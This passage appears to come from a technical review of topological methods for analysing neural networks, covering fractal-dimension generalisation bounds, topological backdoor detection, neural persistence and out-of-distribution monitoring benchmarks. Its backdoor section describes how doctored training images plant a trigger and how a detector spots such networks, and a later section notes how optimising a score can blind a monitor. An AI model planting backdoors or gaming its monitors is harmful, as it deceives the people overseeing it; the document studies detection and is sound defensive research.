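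Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tried the method of Corneanu's group and found that it was often unreliable and did not scale to larger networks. In many of their networks, numerical problems with the distances between units made the barcodes degenerate.

### The dimension of a training path

Birdal and colleagues proposed studying the path that a network's weights take during training. After each step, the weights form one point in a space with one dimension per weight. The persistent-homology dimension, which Tulchinskii and colleagues applied to text, describes how thoroughly the path fills the space around it.

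If the total length of the minimum spanning tree of $k$ points from the path grows in proportion to $k^m$, the estimated dimension is

$$d=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

On a smooth curve, extra points mostly split existing edges, so the total edge length stays close to the length of the curve. This gives $m=0$ and a dimension of 1. If the points fill a square, quadrupling their number makes the edges about half as long, so the total roughly doubles. This gives $m=1/2$ and a dimension of 2.

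The formal definition raises each edge length to a power $\alpha$ before adding:

$$E_\alpha(X)=\sum_{e}|e|^\alpha,$$

where $e$ runs over the edges of the minimum spanning tree of a finite set $X$. The dimension of the path is the smallest $\alpha$ for which $E_\alpha$ stays bounded over all finite sets of points on it (strictly, the infimum of such values). *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) gives a related definition for random samples, which also covers loops and higher-dimensional features.

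Birdal and colleagues proved that a low dimension limits the generalisation gap. For $n$ training examples, with $n$ large enough, the gap anywhere on the path is with probability at least $1-\gamma$ no more than

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $M$ limits how strongly the path depends on the training data. With 50,000 examples and $B=L=1$, the first term alone is 0.17 for a dimension of 2 and 0.19 for a dimension of 3. Nobody has a practical way to measure $M$, so the bound doesn't give a usable number for a real network.

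As a practical test, they computed the dimension from the last 200 or 1,000 training steps of several image classifiers. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, they ranked the runs by dimension and by generalisation gap, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes (numbers of examples per training step). Runs with the same batch size differed in their learning rate, which sets how far the weights move per step, so the learning rate could have influenced both the dimension and the gap.

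### Where the correlation fails

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues examined this possibility in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), training networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes, on house prices as well as images. They also tested the version of fractal dimension from *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023), which measures the distance between two sets of weights by how much their losses differ on each training example. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap.

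| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Length of the final weight vector | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

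The length of the weight vector correlates more strongly than either dimension in every row, although the sign of the correlation differs between house prices and images. On images, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is also a better predictor than either dimension, and an engineer knows that ratio before training starts.

Tan and colleagues then held the batch size fixed and removed the part of each correlation that the learning rate explains. This left 24 cases, from four networks with six batch sizes each. For the Euclidean dimension, only eight correlations had a p-value clearly below 0.05, and three of those were negative, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The loss-based dimension had 17 significant correlations, but seven were negative, all on house prices, and some of these were strong (down to −0.82). Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the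 better measure because the learning rate explains less of its correlation, but the change of sign makes it hard to use on a new problem.

Their next test matters more for monitoring. They first trained networks on random labels until the networks memorised them, then continued training on the correct labels. This starting point makes networks generalise poorly. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were higher in the networks that generalised poorly, as expected if higher dimension indicates worse generalisation. For a fully connected network on MNIST and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower, so a monitor based on them would have rated the worse networks as better.

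Both dimensions also failed to follow the generalisation gap when Tan and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. They found no pattern that explains when the measures work. They used plain gradient descent with constant learning rates to stay close to the theorems' assumptions, so their results don't cover the more elaborate training methods that most large models use.

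### Bounds for real training runs

There is also a gap between the theorem and the experiments. A real training run has a finite number of steps, and any finite set of points has dimension 0 under the formal definition. The positive values in the experiments come from fitting a growth rate to a limited range of sample sizes. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem by using the sum $E_\alpha$ itself. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\zeta$ the gap at every step of the studied part of the run is at most

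$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K E_\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},\qquad K=2\left(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The term $I$ is the total mutual information between the training data and the path, a measure of how much the path depends on the particular examples.

The topology contributes little to the bound. With 50,000 examples, $B=L=1$, $\alpha=1$ and a spanning tree of length 10, the first term is 0.038. Doubling the length of the tree raises it only to 0.040, because the length enters through a logarithm. If $\zeta$ is 0.05, the last term is 0.016 when $I$ is zero but 0.67 when $I$ is 5,000. Researchers can't compute $I$ for practical training methods, so the part of the bound they can measure may matter least. Tan and colleagues had already suggested that a large mutual-information term could explain the failures they saw.

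In experiments on vision transformers and graph networks, Andreeva and colleagues report that their new measures correlate better with the generalisation gap than the persistent-homology dimension does. They compute each correlation across runs that differ in only one training setting, then average the results, which reduces the influence of the other settings. But with $\alpha=1$ and ordinary distance, $E_\alpha$ is the total length of the spanning tree, so larger steps increase it even if the path keeps its shape. The learning rate could therefore affect $E_\alpha$ at least as much as it affects the dimension.

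*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes more recent work by Tuci and colleagues that removes the mutual-information term and instead assumes that replacing a few training examples changes the path's losses only slightly. This makes the theory more tractable, but applying the bound still requires knowing how stable the training method is. There appears to be no direct reply to the failures that Tan's group found. Those failures are compatible with a bound anyway, because it limits the size of the generalisation gap but doesn't rank the networks below that limit.

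### Backdoored models

An attacker can plant a backdoor by mixing doctored examples into the training data. For example, they might put a small mark on some pictures of the digit 9 and label them 0. The trained network recognises ordinary 9s but reads a marked 9 as a 0. Its accuracy on clean test images is normal, so the usual metrics don't reveal the backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues looked for backdoors in the correlation graph of a network's units. They defined the distance between two units as one minus their correlation, even for units in different layers with no direct connection. They first compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 networks, all trained on MNIST, using data that included marked images. The backdoored networks had lower average H0 deaths, which means their units were more strongly correlated. Their longest-lived loop also lasted longer.

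In backdoored networks, these loops often contained an edge between an early layer and a late one. Zheng and colleagues interpret such edges as shortcuts, because an early unit that detects the mark can largely determine the prediction. The mechanism is plausible, but only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long shortcuts in their most persistent loops, so it may not explain the others.

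A defender wouldn't normally have the marked images. The practical detector therefore starts with a few clean ones and works as follows:

1. Change individual pixels or small patches to make many variants of each image.
2. Run the variants through the network and compute the correlations between its units.
3. Reduce the H0 and H1 barcodes to 12 numbers, including the longest lifetime and the average death.
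4. Give these numbers to a small classifier that has learned from other networks known to be clean or backdoored.

They made four collections of 120 to 140 networks, half of them backdoored, and used 80% of each collection for training and 20% for testing. They also used networks from TrojAI, a public competition whose images show artificial traffic signs. The table gives the AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones.

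| Networks | Topology | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| ResNet50, TrojAI | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121, TrojAI | 0.69 | 0.63 |

These are among the strongest results for any topological detector, and each score applies to a single model, which is what the defender wants to judge. One rival method also uses the correlation matrix but without homology, taking its largest singular values and its overall size at several thresholds. It reached 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets, so the correlations alone contain part of the signal, but the topological features added a good deal.

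The first four rows probably overstate how well the method detects unfamiliar attacks. Every backdoored network in these collections learned the same shape of mark, placed in a random corner, and the classifier was trained on other networks with that mark. TrojAI is a harder test because its marks are random polygons and the share of doctored training images varies from 5% to 50%. On TrojAI, the DenseNet result drops to 0.69, and the method's accuracy of 62% is no better than its closest rival's 63%. The test sets in the first four rows also held only 24 to 28 networks, though Zheng and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

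The three published detectors used for comparison date from 2019 and 2020, so the results don't show how the topological method performs against later ones. Zheng and colleagues also leave out stealthier attacks and attacks outside computer vision. Applying the method to a large language model would require training a collection of similar models, some with known backdoors and some without, which would be very expensive.

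Their convergence theorem gives a number of independent samples that is enough to estimate the diagrams to a chosen accuracy. For 140 networks with 1,496 units each, about 36,000 samples per network are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, if the theorem's two constants for the size of the activations are both 1. The guarantee doesn't cover the practical detector, however many variants it uses, because variants of a few images aren't independent samples. Computation is also a problem, because a complete complex on 1,496 units has 558 million simplices, and doubling the number of units would multiply that by about eight.

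### Training on a topological quantity

Some researchers also use topology to train models. Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, add an H0 quantity to the training loss. They represent each prompt and each reference answer in a batch as one vector, compute the minimum spanning tree of these vectors, and keep the edges that join a prompt to an answer. The extra loss is low when the model's own shift from prompt to answer points in the same direction as the edge.

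Qwen2.5 7B trained this way got an average score of 67.8 from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), compared with 64.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers won 58.4% of direct comparisons. Pan and colleagues also report that spanning-tree edges worked better than random pairs, nearest neighbours or each prompt's own answer. However, they take the prompt vectors from the model's last layer and the answer vectors from its input layer. If these form two well-separated clusters, the spanning tree has only one edge between them, and the loss would guide just one prompt per batch.

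Birdal and colleagues had earlier added the dimension of the recent training path to the loss of a small image classifier. Test accuracy improved, most clearly at learning rates where ordinary training worked poorly.

Both methods may be useful for training, but they make the quantity less useful for monitoring. Suppose that half of all models are faulty, and that a topological score is high in 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. A low score then reduces the probability of a fault from 50% to 10%. But if training pushes the score down in every model without repairing the faults, every model gets a low score, and the probability of a fault given a low score is still 50%.

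Training a network to lower its score may not repair the fault the score is meant to detect, because there is often an easier way to lower it. For example, the dimension of a training path falls if successive steps line up more closely, whether or not the network generalises better. Pan and colleagues' loss doesn't shorten the H0 bars directly, but it moves the vectors that determine them, so a barcode threshold set on ordinary models may no longer suit models trained with that loss.

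Keeping a topological score out of the loss function only partly protects it from optimisation. If engineers train 50 models and release the one with the best score, they are still optimising for that score, and some of the released model's apparent improvement will come from factors unrelated to its quality.

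## Whether simpler statistics explain the signal

Several of the more successful scores depend mainly on H0, including the mean bar length that separates Datta and colleagues' batches of images, the mean H0 death that ranks first among the features in Fay and colleagues' prompts, and topological uncertainty. H0 bars come from the edges of a spanning tree, so they change when points spread out or signals get stronger, even if the shape stays the same. If these scores detect only such changes, an average distance or a vector length would work as well with far less computation.

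### Two clouds with the same shape

Take two clouds of points in 512 dimensions, the width of the layer that Datta and colleagues studied. Every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one cloud and 1.3 in the other. The average squared distance between two points is $2\sigma^2d$, so typical distances are

$$\sqrt{2\times512}\times1=32\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{2\times512}\times1.3=41.6.$$

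Every H0 bar is therefore about 30% longer in the second cloud, although the two clouds have the same shape. Dividing each cloud by its average distance would make the barcodes match, apart from random variation.

In Datta and colleagues' experiment, the mean bar was about 31% longer for EMNIST than for MNIST, so a modest difference in how widely the activations spread could produce the whole gap. Datta and colleagues don't report that spread, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

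On MNIST, the longest H0 bar was typically longer for training images than for EMNIST images. This is evidence against uniform stretching, which would have lengthened the longest EMNIST bars by 30% too. The distances between close neighbours must have grown without the widest gaps growing.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, would produce this pattern. If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, the last hidden layer's vectors for each class converge towards a single point, and the class centres end up equally far apart. The vectors for unfamiliar images may converge less, because training never pulled them together.

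Suppose a batch has 15 images from each of ten classes, and the class centres are 10 units apart in 512 dimensions. Of the 149 finite H0 bars, 140 join images of the same class and nine join different classes. In the table, every distance takes its typical value, and only the standard deviation of each coordinate around the class centre varies.

| Standard deviation | Bars within classes | Bars between classes | Mean bar |
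|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 10.02 | 1.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | 10.05 | 1.51 |

The mean bar length grows by 25%, but the longest bar grows by only 0.3%. Both clouds have ten clusters, so the number of components at the scale of the classes is the same. The average distance from each vector to the centre of its predicted class would show the difference without a barcode. Neural collapse could also explain why Datta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test images had longer bars than the training images, since a network should group the vectors of each class most tightly for the images it was trained on.

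Neural collapse differs from topological simplification. A class whose points formed a tiny ring would have collapsed in size but would still have a loop. Telling the two apart would require rescaling each class to a standard size before looking for loops.

Some detectors use neural collapse without computing homology. *MahaVar* (2026) scores an input by how much its distances to the class centres vary. In a collapsed network, a normal input is close to one class centre and far from the others, so its distances vary more than those of an input that falls between classes.

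More collapse doesn't necessarily improve detection, though. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) finds that centre loss, a training term that pulls each vector towards its class centre, makes detection worse. This may be because the network then pulls unfamiliar images into the same tight clusters.

### Neural persistence

The best-documented comparison between a topological measure and a simpler one concerns a network's weights. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, proposed a measure of a trained network's complexity that needs no input data. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so all values lie between 0 and 1. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the units enter the filtration at 1, and the edges follow from heaviest to lightest. A component that merges at an edge of weight $w$ has a lifetime of $1-w$.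 The neural persistence of the layer is

$$\mathrm{NP}=\Big(\sum_{w\in T}(1-w)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $T$ holds the edge weights of the maximum spanning tree and $p$ is usually 2.

The toy layer from the first section has weights 2, 0.5, −1 and 3, which become 0.67, 0.17, 0.33 and 1. Its spanning tree uses the edges 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so the lifetimes are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The neural persistence is about 0.75. Dividing by $\sqrt3$, the largest value three edges could give, normalises this to 0.43. Rieck and colleagues average the normalised values over all layers.

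Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. Engineers usually stop when the error on a held-out validation set no longer falls. Rieck and colleagues stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which frees the validation data for training. They compared the two rules in 625 settings on Fashion-MNIST. On average, the topological rule stopped half an epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower.

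Rieck and colleagues also tried a simpler statistic, the norm of all the weights. The stopping rule never triggered, which they took to suggest that neural persistence captures information that the weights as a whole would hide. But the rule would also never trigger if the norm kept growing throughout training. The test rules out only this norm as a substitute, and other simple statistics might still work.

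### The variance of the weights

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues found that the variance of the weights works as a substitute for neural persistence. They point out that a maximum spanning tree always contains the heaviest edge of every unit, so neural persistence depends mostly on how large these edges are compared with the largest weight in the network. In trained networks, low variance usually goes with a low average weight. Even the heaviest edge of a typical unit is then light, and neural persistence is high.

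The arrangement of the weights can also change neural persistence without changing their variance. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, and four of its nine weights are 1 and the rest 0.1. If the four heavy edges join two inputs to two outputs, they form a loop, so the maximum spanning tree contains only three of them and two light edges, and the neural persistence is 1.27. If the heavy edges form no loop, the tree contains all four and one light edge, and the neural persistence is 0.90.

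Girrbach and colleagues tested whether arrangement matters in practice by shuffling the weights within each matrix, which keeps the variance but destroys the arrangement. They trained 20 networks of each design on MNIST, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In classifiers with a single layer of weights, shuffling changed neural persistence a lot. In networks with two to four layers, it had a significant effect in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer but in none of the 144 tests on later layers.

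Zero significant results in 144 tests is suspiciously low, since a 5% threshold should give about seven false positives. The likely reason is that the test treats the shuffled and unshuffled matrices as independent, although each shuffled matrix comes from the same network as an unshuffled one. A paired test would be more sensitive. The size of the changes in neural persistence is better evidence. In later layers, the changes were mostly below 0.02, about as much as neural persistence varies between networks with different starting weights.

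Once the arrangement of the weights is set aside, their variance explains nearly all the differences in neural persistence between networks. Girrbach and colleagues predicted neural persistence from the logarithm of the variance, separately for each network design and data set. In each of the 72 cases, the prediction explained at least 93% of the differences between the 20 networks, and usually more than 98%.

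The variance also worked as a stopping rule. It stopped training 1.3 to 2.3 epochs later than neural persistence did, depending on the data set, and test accuracy was up to 0.02 percentage points higher. Girrbach and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with Rieck's code and advice, and suspect that the networks' training settings differed.

These results cover small, fully connected networks. For those with more than one layer, they leave little reason to compute neural persistence.

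### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues' replacement is deep graph persistence. It first standardises each layer's weights, which reduces the influence of variance. It then considers the whole network at once. For each input unit $a$ and output unit $b$, it finds the path whose weakest edge is as strong as possible:

$$\Theta(a,b)=\max_{\text{paths from }a\text{ to }b}\ \min_{\text{edges }e\text{ on the path}} w_e.$$

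If one path has edges of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has edges of 0.5 and 0.4, their weakest edges are 0.2 and 0.4, and $\Theta$ is the larger of these, 0.4. The $\Theta$ values form a single matrix, and deep graph persistence is the neural persistence of that matrix. Deep graph persistence no longer follows the variance, but it was no better as a stopping rule.

Deep graph persistence was more useful for detecting shifted data. Girrbach and colleagues replaced the weights with the signals that one image sends through the network, then ran the batch test in which topological uncertainty had done worse than softmax outputs in seven of twelve comparisons. They also tested MAGDiff, which compares all the signals in the last layer with their class averages and uses no homology. The table gives the percentage of cases detected with 200 images per set, with deep graph persistence first and MAGDiff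 second.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 19.7 / 27.6 | 13.1 / 10.5 | 30.2 / 23.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 51.0 | 55.6 / 45.9 | 91.1 / 65.8 |
| Pixels turned black | 89.4 / 63.8 | 67.5 / 55.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 |
| Uniform noise | 39.2 / 20.8 | 45.2 / 32.8 | 78.7 / 52.3 |

Deep graph persistence beat MAGDiff in ten of the twelve comparisons, topological uncertainty in eleven and softmax in nine. It raised false alarms on at most 2.1% of clean sets, so excessive sensitivity doesn't explain its lead. However, it was worse than the baselines at detecting rotated and zoomed images, which the table omits.

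MAGDiff beats topological uncertainty in nine of the twelve comparisons, so reducing the signals to a spanning tree seems to have hurt detection more than it helped, at least without standardisation. On MNIST, standardising the layers raised topological uncertainty's detection of Gaussian noise from 51% to 87%. The path construction alone raised it to 82%, and the two together raised it to 91%. Girrbach and colleagues don't report results for a standardised version of MAGDiff, and that comparison would show whether the tree is needed.

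### Distance and energy scores on current benchmarks

For single inputs, the simplest rivals measure distance or size directly. Let $h(x)$ be the last hidden layer's vector for an input and $f_c(x)$ the output for class $c$. Two common scores, as defined in *MM++* (2026), are

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}(x)\rVert,\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}.$$

Here $h_{(k)}(x)$ is the $k$-th nearest training vector and $T$ is a constant, often 1. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

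The nearest-neighbour score is closely related to H0, because a distant outlier adds just one bar to a reference cloud's barcode. With $k=1$, the score is the length of that bar and can be found without computing a barcode.

The energy score keeps the overall size of the outputs, which softmax discards. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 2.41, and outputs of 12, 11 and 10 give 12.41, but the softmax confidence is 67% in both cases.

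Mahalanobis distance, which also served as a baseline in the adversarial experiments, accounts for the data's spread around the class centres. If the spread is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a vector 4 units from a centre has a distance of 1 in the wide direction and 4 in the narrow one. Mahalanobis++ first scales every vector to length 1. The relative versions also subtract the distance to the data as a whole.

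In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. Their unfamiliar images are 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show something outside its 1,000 classes. The table gives results in percent, with normal images as the positive class. The last two columns are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results.

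| Score | FPR95, ResNet50 | FPR95, EVA02-L | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.8 | 70.5 | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 69.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 65.0 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 79.6 |

None of these detectors would make a good alarm on such difficult images, since the lowest FPR95 for any combination of detector and model was 64.4%. The nearest-neighbour score does worse on average than plain confidence, which is discouraging for any per-input H0 score that amounts to the same distance.

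Detectors do much better on older test sets. With EVA02-L, the best detector's FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% on 14 other collections. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on six of them, while nearest neighbours was not the best on any. On a collection of textures, the best AUROC was 94.1%, and even the older ResNet50 reached 91.2%. Topological uncertainty scored 57.3% on textures, but it used a CIFAR-10 network, so the comparison is rough.

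None of the 21 detectors uses vector length alone, but comparing Mahalanobis++ with ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows the effect of length, because the two differ only in that Mahalanobis++ removes it. Removing it lowered the FPR95 on seven of the eight models, including DINOv3-7B, where it fell from 93.0% to 74.8%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) had already reported that this version was the best method for 30 of 44 ImageNet models. In these classifiers, differences in length seem to obscure the signal more than they contribute to it, much as signal strength did in topological uncertainty.

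None of the 21 detectors is topological either. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) groups methods for already trained networks by whether they use outputs, distances, gradients, features or densities, and has no topological category. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) offers a standard benchmark with a public leaderboard, so a direct comparison would be easy to arrange. It would need several models and data sets, because no method in the OpenOOD results is best everywhere and the ranking depends on the model, as *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) notes.

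### Controls that would isolate topology

A few controls would show how much of a barcode's signal remains after removing size and spread.

| Control | How to apply it | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled clouds | Divide each cloud's distances by their mean | Differences in overall spread |
| Matched norms | Scale all vectors to length 1, or compare inputs with similar vector lengths | Differences in activation strength |
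| Matched pairwise distances | Choose subsamples whose distances have the same distribution | Differences in how many pairs are close together |
| Equal batches | Use the same number of points and of classes | Differences caused by sparser sampling |
| Shuffled units | Shuffle each unit's activations across the inputs | Coordination between units |

Datta and colleagues used batches of equal size, but the number of classes differed, and they report none of the other controls.

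Matching every labelled pairwise distance would leave nothing to detect, because those distances completely determine the barcode. Matching only their distribution still allows the points to be arranged differently, which can change the barcode. For example, suppose four points have three distances of 1 and three of 1.5. If the short distances form a chain, the finite H0 bars are 1, 1 and 1. If they form a triangle, the bars are 1, 1 and 1.5. Both arrangements have the same distribution of distances, with an average of 1.25, so the difference in H0 comes from how the points are grouped.

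Shuffling each unit's activations preserves that unit's mean and variance. It also preserves the average squared distance between points, because that distance is a sum over units and each unit keeps the same values. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying models of brain circuits, uses a similar control for recordings over time. It shifts each neuron's activity by a different amount, reruns the whole analysis, and compares the longest lifetime in the real data with those in the shuffled data. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so strong claims need many more shuffles.

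Passing this control doesn't prove that a cloud has an interesting shape, because shuffling also destroys ordinary correlations and clusters. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and calls the choice of control one of its most consequential decisions. It ranks feature shuffling as the weakest. In its strictest test, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every control. For activation clouds, a stronger control would be a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, which keeps the correlations between units but has no clusters or holes.

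### Results where loops or wiring mattered

Some topological results pass one or more of these controls. The long loop in the grokking experiments formed in normalised vectors, on a task where a circle was the expected shape, so it wasn't just a convenient statistic picked afterwards. The backdoor detector from Zheng's group uses correlations, which ignore the size of the activations, and its barcode features clearly outperform simpler statistics of the same correlation matrix.

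The evidence from Fay and colleagues is more mixed. Shuffling the units removed their neuron-level signal, though a correlation coefficient might detect the same signal. For their point clouds of prompts, they note that H0 deaths and loop births are closely linked in theory. Later loop births are therefore not independent evidence of a change in shape. The number of loops and the ratio of death to birth are better candidates, because neither depends on scale.

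Malhotra and colleagues make the most direct comparison between loops and simple geometry. In their fine-tuning runs, the loops kept changing after the cloud's centre, total variance and mean pairwise distance had settled, so the loops reflect a change these three measures don't capture.

The signal may still have a simple explanation. All three measures summarise the cloud as a whole, so movements of individual prompts in different directions can largely cancel out. The Wasserstein distance between barcodes adds up many small changes, which can't cancel in the same way. Malhotra and colleagues also compare their clouds with Gaussian ones, but these have equal spread in every direction, unlike most real activations. A closer baseline would be the average distance each prompt's vector moves between checkpoints. If this distance also settled before the loops did, the case for a real change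 in shape would be much stronger.

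## Stress tests and the requirements of monitoring

A monitor compares each new score with a threshold set on earlier data, so the score has to stay roughly the same when nothing is wrong. If the score also changes with batch size, layer or model version, engineers need to know which of these changes matter and set a new threshold for each.

### Number of points and layer

Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, measured several of these effects on CIFAR-100 in three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Świder scaled every activation vector to mean zero and variance one, so differences in overall activation strength can't explain the results, and then made a separate point cloud for each class.

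Świder compared the barcode of VGG19's representations of all 500 training images in a class with barcodes computed from 50 to 475 of those images. For loops and cavities, the bottleneck distance fell slightly up to about 250 images, then stayed about level until the two point clouds were identical, when it reached zero. This plateau doesn't show that 250 images are enough, because the bottleneck distance depends only on the worst-matched feature, and a few missing images can keep it high.

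The number of images affected other summaries too. In the last layers, larger clouds had far more loops, while in earlier layers the average number was about the same with 500 images as with 200. The median cavity in VGG19 formed about 0.1 earlier in the filtration with 500 images than with 100. Świder concludes that one should compare only clouds with equal numbers of points, so a monitor would need a fixed batch size even when traffic is low.

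Świder also drew two separate sets of images from each class and compared all the resulting barcodes. The table gives average bottleneck distances, first for all pairs of sets (nearly all from different classes) and then for pairs from the same class.

| Network and layer | H0, all pairs | H0, same class | H1, all pairs | H1, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.023 |
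| VGG19, layer 16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| ResNet18, stage 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ResNet18, stage 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the deepest layers, the loops (H1) of two image sets from the same class differ almost as much as those of two sets from different classes, so nearly all of the H1 distance there is sampling variation. H0 distances separate the classes slightly better, but in layer 16 of VGG19 the gap between same-class and different-class distances is 0.03, which is less than their standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05.

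A barcode doesn't record where a point cloud lies in activation space. Two classes can form clouds of the same shape in different places, and their barcodes will match even though the distance between their centres would easily tell them apart. A topological monitor could miss an unfamiliar batch for the same reason.

Training and test images had nearly identical barcodes when the two sets contained equal numbers of images. Świder takes this as a sign that the networks had not simply memorised the training images. The result is less encouraging for monitoring. Classifiers usually make more errors on test images, and if these networks did, the barcodes didn't reflect it.

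### Architecture, fine-tuning and random seed

The normal range of a topological measure also depends on the kind of network. In the ViT, the median number of loops per class was around 500 in the middle blocks and fell to around 300 in block 11, while in both ResNets it rose sharply in the last stage. The average distance between classes grew with depth in ResNet18 but shrank in ResNet50. Architecture may not be the only cause of the ViT's different pattern, since the ViT was also the only one of these networks that Świder fine-tuned from a pre-trained model.

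Activation graphs also have a problem with modern architectures. Datta and colleagues point out that a graph between two neighbouring layers leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. They conclude that the usual construction can't be used on networks with such connections. That seems too strong, since Goibert's group got good results with a related method on ResNets, which have skip connections. But a monitor that uses only graphs between neighbouring layers would miss the signal's path through the skip connections.

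Fine-tuning is more common than a change of architecture. Świder compared a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with the same network after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Their barcodes were similar in the early layers but diverged starting in the middle layers. A threshold for an early layer might therefore still work after fine-tuning, but one for a late layer probably wouldn't.

The evidence on random seeds is more reassuring. Purvine's group found that the pattern of distances between layers was stable across seeds, with an average correlation of about 0.91. Świder notes that the same layer in two of the group's separately trained networks differed less than two different layers within one network.

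### Outliers and noise

Świder tried removing outliers with the local outlier factor, which flags points whose surroundings are much sparser than those of their neighbours. In VGG19 and ResNet18, this changed the average distances by at most 0.02, but these networks had hardly any outliers to remove. The ViT had about ten outliers per class of 500 images in its first blocks, and more than 50 in some classes in block 11.

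Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, added outliers to point clouds. They drew 1,000 clouds of 1,000 points each from 20 shapes in two or three dimensions, then trained a support vector machine to tell from the H1 barcode whether a shape had 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 holes, a task on which guessing would score 0.20. They trained on clean clouds and tested on both clean and altered ones. The table compares the accuracy of a tuned summary of the barcode, a simple list of the ten longest lifetimes, and PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds.

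| Test clouds | Tuned summary | Ten longest lifetimes | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Rotated | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Up to 10% outliers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

This is a strong result for persistent homology, but it came from a filtration designed to resist outliers. That filtration uses each point's average distance to its 30 nearest neighbours, so isolated points enter late. The plain Vietoris–Rips filtration, which Datta's and Fay's groups used on activations, lacks this protection. The shapes also had only two or three dimensions, where noise distorts a barcode much less than in a layer with hundreds of units.

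The barcode methods scored exactly the same in all three runs, while PointNet's accuracy with outliers ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. The identical scores show only that the support vector machine gives the same answer when retrained on the same barcodes, not how much a neural network's barcodes would change if the network were retrained.

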